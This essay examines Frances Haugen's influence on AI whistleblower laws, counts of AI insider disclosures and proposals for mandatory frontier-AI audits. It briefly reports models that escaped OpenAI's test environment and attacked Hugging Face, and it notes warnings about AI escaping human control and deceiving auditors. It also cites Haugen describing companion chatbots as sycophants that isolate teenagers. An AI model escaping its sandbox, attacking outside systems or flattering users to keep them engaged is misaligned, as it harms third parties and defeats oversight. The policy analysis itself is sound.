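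The signers explained that their contracts prevented them from saying more. This was true even of Kokotajlo, who was free to criticise OpenAI because he had refused the exit agreement, but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. The material Haugen took was also confidential, but because Facebook was a listed company, she could give it to the SEC as evidence that the company had misled investors.

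OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and its employees mainly feared future systems that nobody could control. A company that builds something dangerous is not obviously deceiving anyone if its executives openly say that it may be dangerous. OpenAI whistleblowers did file a complaint with the SEC in July 2024, but it alleged that the company's agreements with employees illegally discouraged them from going to regulators. That was a narrower claim than Haugen's, and even if the SEC accepted it in full, that would not show whether OpenAI's models were safe.

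Contracts explain only part of the vagueness. Platformer also objected that people who sign such letters say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice, which they could describe without revealing a secret. Some of the insiders became more specific under oath. Saunders told senators that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, an allegation similar to one Microsoft had denied in June. Investigators could check these claims, though neither witness produced the kind of internal record that Haugen had.

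### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Saunders and Toner gave this evidence on 17 September 2024 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Harris and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher on AI ethics (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Nobody said Haugen's name at the hearing, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), although Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired her testimony three years earlier, was chairing again and Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican in 2021, also took part. Her name is also absent from Saunders's written testimony and from *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024).

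Blumenthal feared that Congress would act as slowly and weakly on AI as it had on social media, and said the lesson of that experience was not to trust big technology companies. Haugen's evidence had surely helped him reach that view, but so had several years of other hearings. Toner, Saunders and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, did not compare AI with social media in their opening statements. Hawley contrasted the witnesses with the AI executives who had testified earlier, who he said always seemed to have a financial interest in their predictions.

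Harris had the most direct link to the Facebook Haugen knew. He had worked there from 2018 to 2023, on the civic integrity team and then on responsible AI, and told senators that neither team still existed. However, he drew a different lesson from the 2018 ranking change, one of the central events in her story. To Haugen, it showed that Facebook rewarded anger and then refused to fix the problem. Harris presented it as an attempt at responsibility. He said Facebook had voluntarily reduced viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family, and TikTok had taken the audience. He concluded that voluntary restraint fails because a less responsible competitor fills the gap. His account supports regulation that binds all competitors at once, while Haugen's supports forcing a company to reveal what it knows.

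The discussion of whistleblower law came closest to Haugen's experience. Toner described an employee wondering whether a concern was "enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me". Haugen's lawyers had gambled that her disclosures would qualify. Toner said existing protections may not apply when no law forbids the dangerous practice. Saunders wanted protection for people who report risks to society as well as those who report crimes, and a government contact who would understand the problem. Mitchell said she had tried to learn when whistleblowing was lawful and found no one to ask. Haugen had similarly complained in 2021 that there was no phone number to call with safety concerns. The witnesses seem to have recognized the problem from their own experience, which is a good reason to take it seriously but not evidence that Haugen influenced them.

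### The laws that followed

California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies, in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Under either measure, an employee could report some dangers without having to present them as a fraud on shareholders.

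| | Securities law, as Haugen used it | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee can report | Misleading investors, or another securities violation | A danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; also breaches of SB 53 | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security; also breaches of law |
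| Who has protection | Mainly employees of listed companies | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees working on AI; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 |

Haugen's disclosure of research linking Instagram to girls' worsening eating disorders would probably not have met California's threshold, which concerns mass casualties or enormous losses. But it might have counted as disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill, if a court accepted that Facebook's ranking software was AI. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard partly because courts have applied it to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe first.

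The federal bill would also make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, let them take retaliation claims to court instead of private arbitration, and entitle them to double back pay. Twenty-two groups supported the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

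Even this version would leave some of Kokotajlo's problem unsolved. A company could still ask departing staff to sign an unenforceable agreement, and many would keep quiet because they did not know it was unenforceable or could not afford to find out. An SEC rule already prohibits imposing such agreements where they impede reports to the commission, and Sayidali and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. They also want the bill to list cancelling shares as a form of retaliation and to cover unpaid outside researchers who test models. Koch runs AIWI and so has a professional interest in stronger protection, but the example of OpenAI supports the argument about shares, because its former employees had already left their jobs but could still lose their equity.

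The documented influence on these laws came through Kokotajlo and the letter. Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements in August 2024, nine months before he introduced his bill. California's SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened, and that report refers to the Right to Warn group's requests. The letter was not SB 53's only source, because SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, already contained whistleblower protections. Haugen had asked Congress in 2021 to protect employees of privately held companies, and Grassley's bill and SB 53 both do so for some AI workers. She was therefore an early advocate of the idea, but AIWI does not credit her with it in its account of how the laws came about.

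### Counting the whistleblowers

AIWI has made the most systematic attempt to document Haugen's case alongside those of AI insiders. It searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and by March 2026 had published 22 that concerned AI safety or frontier AI companies. Six are about named people: Haugen, Kokotajlo, Google's Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru, Microsoft's Shane Jones and Tesla's Lukasz Krupski. The other 16 are about anonymous sources. AIWI worked from public records and news reports and invited the whistleblowers to review their entries, though not all replied. It did not ask the companies for their accounts.

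AIWI concludes that only two of the named cases significantly influenced new legislation. It credits Haugen with influencing the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53. The claim about Haugen is too strong, since both laws existed in draft before she went public. AIWI is inconsistent about Kokotajlo. In its newsletter announcing the study, it credits him with influencing several pieces of legislation, but later in the same newsletter it makes the safer statement that the direct link between his case and policy is unknown.

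Another finding was that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect. Anyone whose allegations were prominent enough to enter the collection had almost certainly attracted some scrutiny, so this result was close to guaranteed. The personal outcomes are more informative because they vary so much. Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 in compensation and was still out of work. Jones kept his job at Microsoft. An employee who knew only Haugen's story would get a misleading idea of what whistleblowers usually gain and lose.

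AIWI also argues that insiders are moving from named to anonymous disclosure. All 16 of its anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, while its six named cases began over several years. But AIWI counts the two groups differently. An anonymous case can be a news story with unnamed sources, a kind of journalism that long predates Haugen, and it can involve many people. More than 30 current and former xAI workers contributed to one about sexual images of children. A count of similar stories from 2018 to 2024 might show much less of a shift.

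Insiders also continued to speak out under their own names. In September 2026, US lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that AI could escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic that month with such a warning, was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the city considered a package of safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing on AI* (2026). Like the signers of 2024, Coxon was known for warning about where the technology was heading rather than for disclosing documents.

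The anonymous case most like Haugen's came from Meta, her former employer. In August 2025, Reuters published details of a 200-page internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had worked with Haugen on the Facebook Files at the Wall Street Journal. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation began. The response was partly due to the subject, since officials tend to react quickly to any threat to children. But the source prompted it without being publicly identified, testifying at a hearing or touring parliaments, which suggests that documents can lead to official action even when the public doesn't know who supplied them.

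Anonymity offers less protection than it once did. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents, then used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal material and work out which employees had seen the information. Such a search would make Haugen's method of collecting documents from an internal forum much riskier. The Signals Network, whose director co-wrote the account of Haugen's first year as a public figure, now works with AIWI to connect AI employees with help. It advises them to find a lawyer as early as possible, whether or not they intend to give their names.

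## Haugen's call for mandatory audits of AI companies

Haugen joined the public debate about AI before OpenAI's exit agreements made news. Washington Post Live listed her among the speakers at an AI summit in October 2023, as co-founder of Beyond the Screen, a nonprofit that works for more transparent social media. Campaigners have since used her story to argue for AI laws. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) argued that with basic guardrails in place she and Arturo Béjar "could have come out years earlier". This is doubtful in Haugen's case, because she joined Facebook only in 2019 and federal law already covered what she gave the SEC and Congress.

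### What she said in 2026

In June 2026 Haugen talked to El País about "AI friends", chatbots that act as companions, which she expected to be the next big legal fight over children. She said Character.ai, which offers such chatbots, boasted that its users spent a median of two hours a day with them. She called these companions sycophants that keep teenagers isolated and on the system. She thought the courts were moving faster this time, since OpenAI faced wrongful-death lawsuits within about three years of releasing ChatGPT, while Instagram had gone close to 15 years without serious legal consequences.

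Haugen made the same complaint about Facebook's ranking. Chatbot companies may be in a weaker legal position, though, because Section 230 covers posts by users, and a chatbot's messages come from the company's own software.

Most of her other recent remarks on AI come from interviews connected with *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about her leak, which opened on 9 October 2026. Haugen consulted on the film and told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that it was "inspired by" her story rather than "based on" it. For instance, the film interweaves her disclosures with the attack on the Capitol, although she came forward about nine months after the attack.

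Haugen hopes that staff at frontier AI companies will "see themselves in the Frances Haugen character" and feel able to speak up, according to *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'* (Nolan, 2026). She told Cadwalladr that people are human beings first, citizens second and employees third. She told El País that insiders can get a document to a journalist without becoming public whistleblowers, and that for every Frances Haugen there are 100 people who do this. She had photographed her own screen because she suspected that Facebook was watching her. A photograph leaves no download record, but it would not defeat the search OpenAI reportedly ran in February 2026 for employees who had seen leaked information.

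Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public. If it does, its employees would gain the securities-law protection that Haugen had and OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowers largely lacked.

Haugen seems to have given two answers in two days on how best to limit harm from AI. KUAR headlined her interview with the radio programme Here and Now *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), referring to the best hope of reining in AI. The next day Nolan reported that she saw independent audits as the best way to reduce harm from AI, provided the law required them of the whole industry, as it entitles outside auditors to examine a bank's books. The answers are compatible because whistleblowers can act now, whereas mandatory audits need a law, and auditors will always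 depend partly on employees who tell them where to look.

### Published research and internal reality

Haugen grants that AI companies publish far more research about their products than Facebook did, but she doubts that this research reflects what is happening inside the companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded part of this. The company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

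Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason why the public reports are incomplete. Some information about the company's safety work could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so rather than publishing it, Anthropic shows it to outside evaluators and has them report their conclusions. METR had worked with the company on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year.

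Haugen's doubt is therefore reasonable, though neither admission shows that what Anthropic leaves out would contradict what it publishes. Unlike Facebook, which kept its surveys from outsiders, Anthropic lets METR examine internal evidence and report on it, so nobody has to leak anything. However, this review is voluntary, and outsiders have no such check on a company that doesn't invite a reviewer.

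Haugen's broader argument is about what outsiders can test. She told Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower*, an interview for Prospect magazine, that society spent 150 years developing ways to govern physical products. Any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and find lead. Meta was the first company to bring an intangible, personalised product to a huge scale. The argument applies less well to AI than to Facebook's feed, because anyone can open ChatGPT and try to make it misbehave. But outsiders cannot test a model the company has not released. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased research system, according to Fortune (2026). Haugen's case for inside access is strong for that kind of danger.

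### The promises from Anthropic and OpenAI

Haugen supports a plan from Amodei, the head of a leading AI company. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this to the inspections that aircraft must pass. Haugen has wanted outside checks on technology companies since 2021, but she backed mandatory outside tests for AI four months after Amodei did.

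On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, sets out Amodei's three steps. First, every frontier AI company would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that the evaluators could verify safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards that limit the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with subjects such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

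Anthropic took the first step alone when Amodei said evaluators would see what the company's risk-assessment teams see and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that critics replied within a week with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

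The critics had reason to want conditions. On 13 October, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Two days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

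OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase and may yet go further, but nobody can hold it to that pledge if it doesn't.

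### What a legal duty would add

A law could give auditors a right of access that a company cannot narrow later. It could also let someone other than the company decide what to remove from a published report. Some removals protect the public, but the company also has a reason to hide embarrassing findings. A regulator could distinguish between the two, much as regulators rule on trade secrets under the EU's Digital Services Act.

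The law would also bind companies that would never volunteer. Haugen's account of Meta after 2021 is a good argument for this. She told El País that for about two years the company seemed to take safety seriously and hired many people to work on it. Then, she said, Elon Musk bought Twitter, dismissed its safety and moderation staff and suffered no consequences, and other companies followed. She was harsher in October, when she said she had seen no change of culture at Meta. Musk has responded favourably to Amodei's plan, according to Karpf, but Haugen's account suggests that a technology executive's support means little without the threat of a penalty.

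Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reach a similar conclusion on economic grounds. Audits cost money, so if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the careless ones. The executive summary cites financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains as precedents and does not mention Haugen. The paper's recommendations do not include a general legal duty to be audited and rely more on government purchasing rules, insurance and accreditation to encourage audits.

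The paper is much more specific than Haugen about what an audit would involve. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards, using non-public information such as training records, computing power allocation and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days.

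Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is the best that current practice achieves, and it still relies heavily on what the company gives auditors. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's word. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception, and neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. This matters for Haugen's proposal because deception was her main accusation against Facebook. An audit law passed now would catch many errors and exaggerations, but a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed, and an employee might be the only person able to expose it.

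The proposals also differ in the risks they cover. Amodei's June proposal listed cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. A law based on Amodei's list could therefore leave out the chatbot companions that worried Haugen in June.

### Objections to mandatory audits

A bank's auditors check its accounts against detailed rules that accountants have developed over many decades. AI companies have no equivalent rules, and Brundage and colleagues say that audits need them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even with good rules, audits are limited in scope. KPMG, for example, gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion about two weeks before the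 bank failed in March 2023.

Auditors may also go easy on a company to keep its business, since in most industries the audited company hires and pays them. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and later protected Haugen. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Some of these researchers work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from wider auditing, but the safeguards would constrain those organizations too.

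Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The standard is sensible, but Anthropic both wrote it and decides who meets it. A law could instead have a public body collect a fee from every frontier company and assign the auditors.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, objects that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection is stronger against Amodei's June plan, which would let an agency block a model, than against Haugen's, because an auditor with standing access can work while the company does and need not delay a release.

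Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher formerly at Google, distrusts the companies' proposals for the opposite reason. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she calls their approach "a ploy for regulatory capture" that helps them avoid liability under existing laws. Brundage and colleagues unintentionally lend this worry some support by listing evidence for use in court among the benefits of audits for AI companies. A company that had passed an audit could tell a jury it had taken reasonable care. Courts have also extracted more from Meta than Congress has, but only after years of alleged harm, which makes litigation a poor model for handling the dangers that most worry AI insiders. Congress could require audits and state that passing one is no defence.

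### Audits and a pause

Haugen does not want AI companies to pause their work. She told Nolan that no past prohibition had allowed proper checks, and that if some developers slowed down, those who refused would win. Her historical claim is too broad, since the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. But training runs are harder to count than missiles, so her point is more plausible for AI than for prohibitions in general.

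Few of those who favour slowing down are asking one company or country to stop on its own. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) describes an October 2025 open letter that sought a ban on developing superintelligence, AI more capable than all of humanity, until it was reliably safe and controllable. Most of the AI company employees who signed another letter in July 2026 wanted the option to slow down later rather than a pause, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that the race changes once competitors fear losing everything together more than they fear losing to each other. A slowdown could hold under that condition, but competitors would still want proof that the others were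 complying.

Haugen's objection applies more directly to a company that slows down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Any rival that keeps training during the delay gains that time on Anthropic.

Haugen says a pause would lack checking, but the audits she wants could supply some of it. Brundage and colleagues give the computing power used in training as an example of a claim that auditors could verify, and a limit on training would need much the same check. Amodei's plan puts evaluators first and limits on pace afterwards. Haugen's objection to a pause would therefore weaken if audits became mandatory.

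Her objection also applies, though less strongly, to audits that only one country requires. A US law would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI but not developers in China. Chinese developers would gain much less from this than from an American pause, because audited companies can keep building. Their advantage would grow if audits delayed new models, or if companies feared that auditors would leak their methods.
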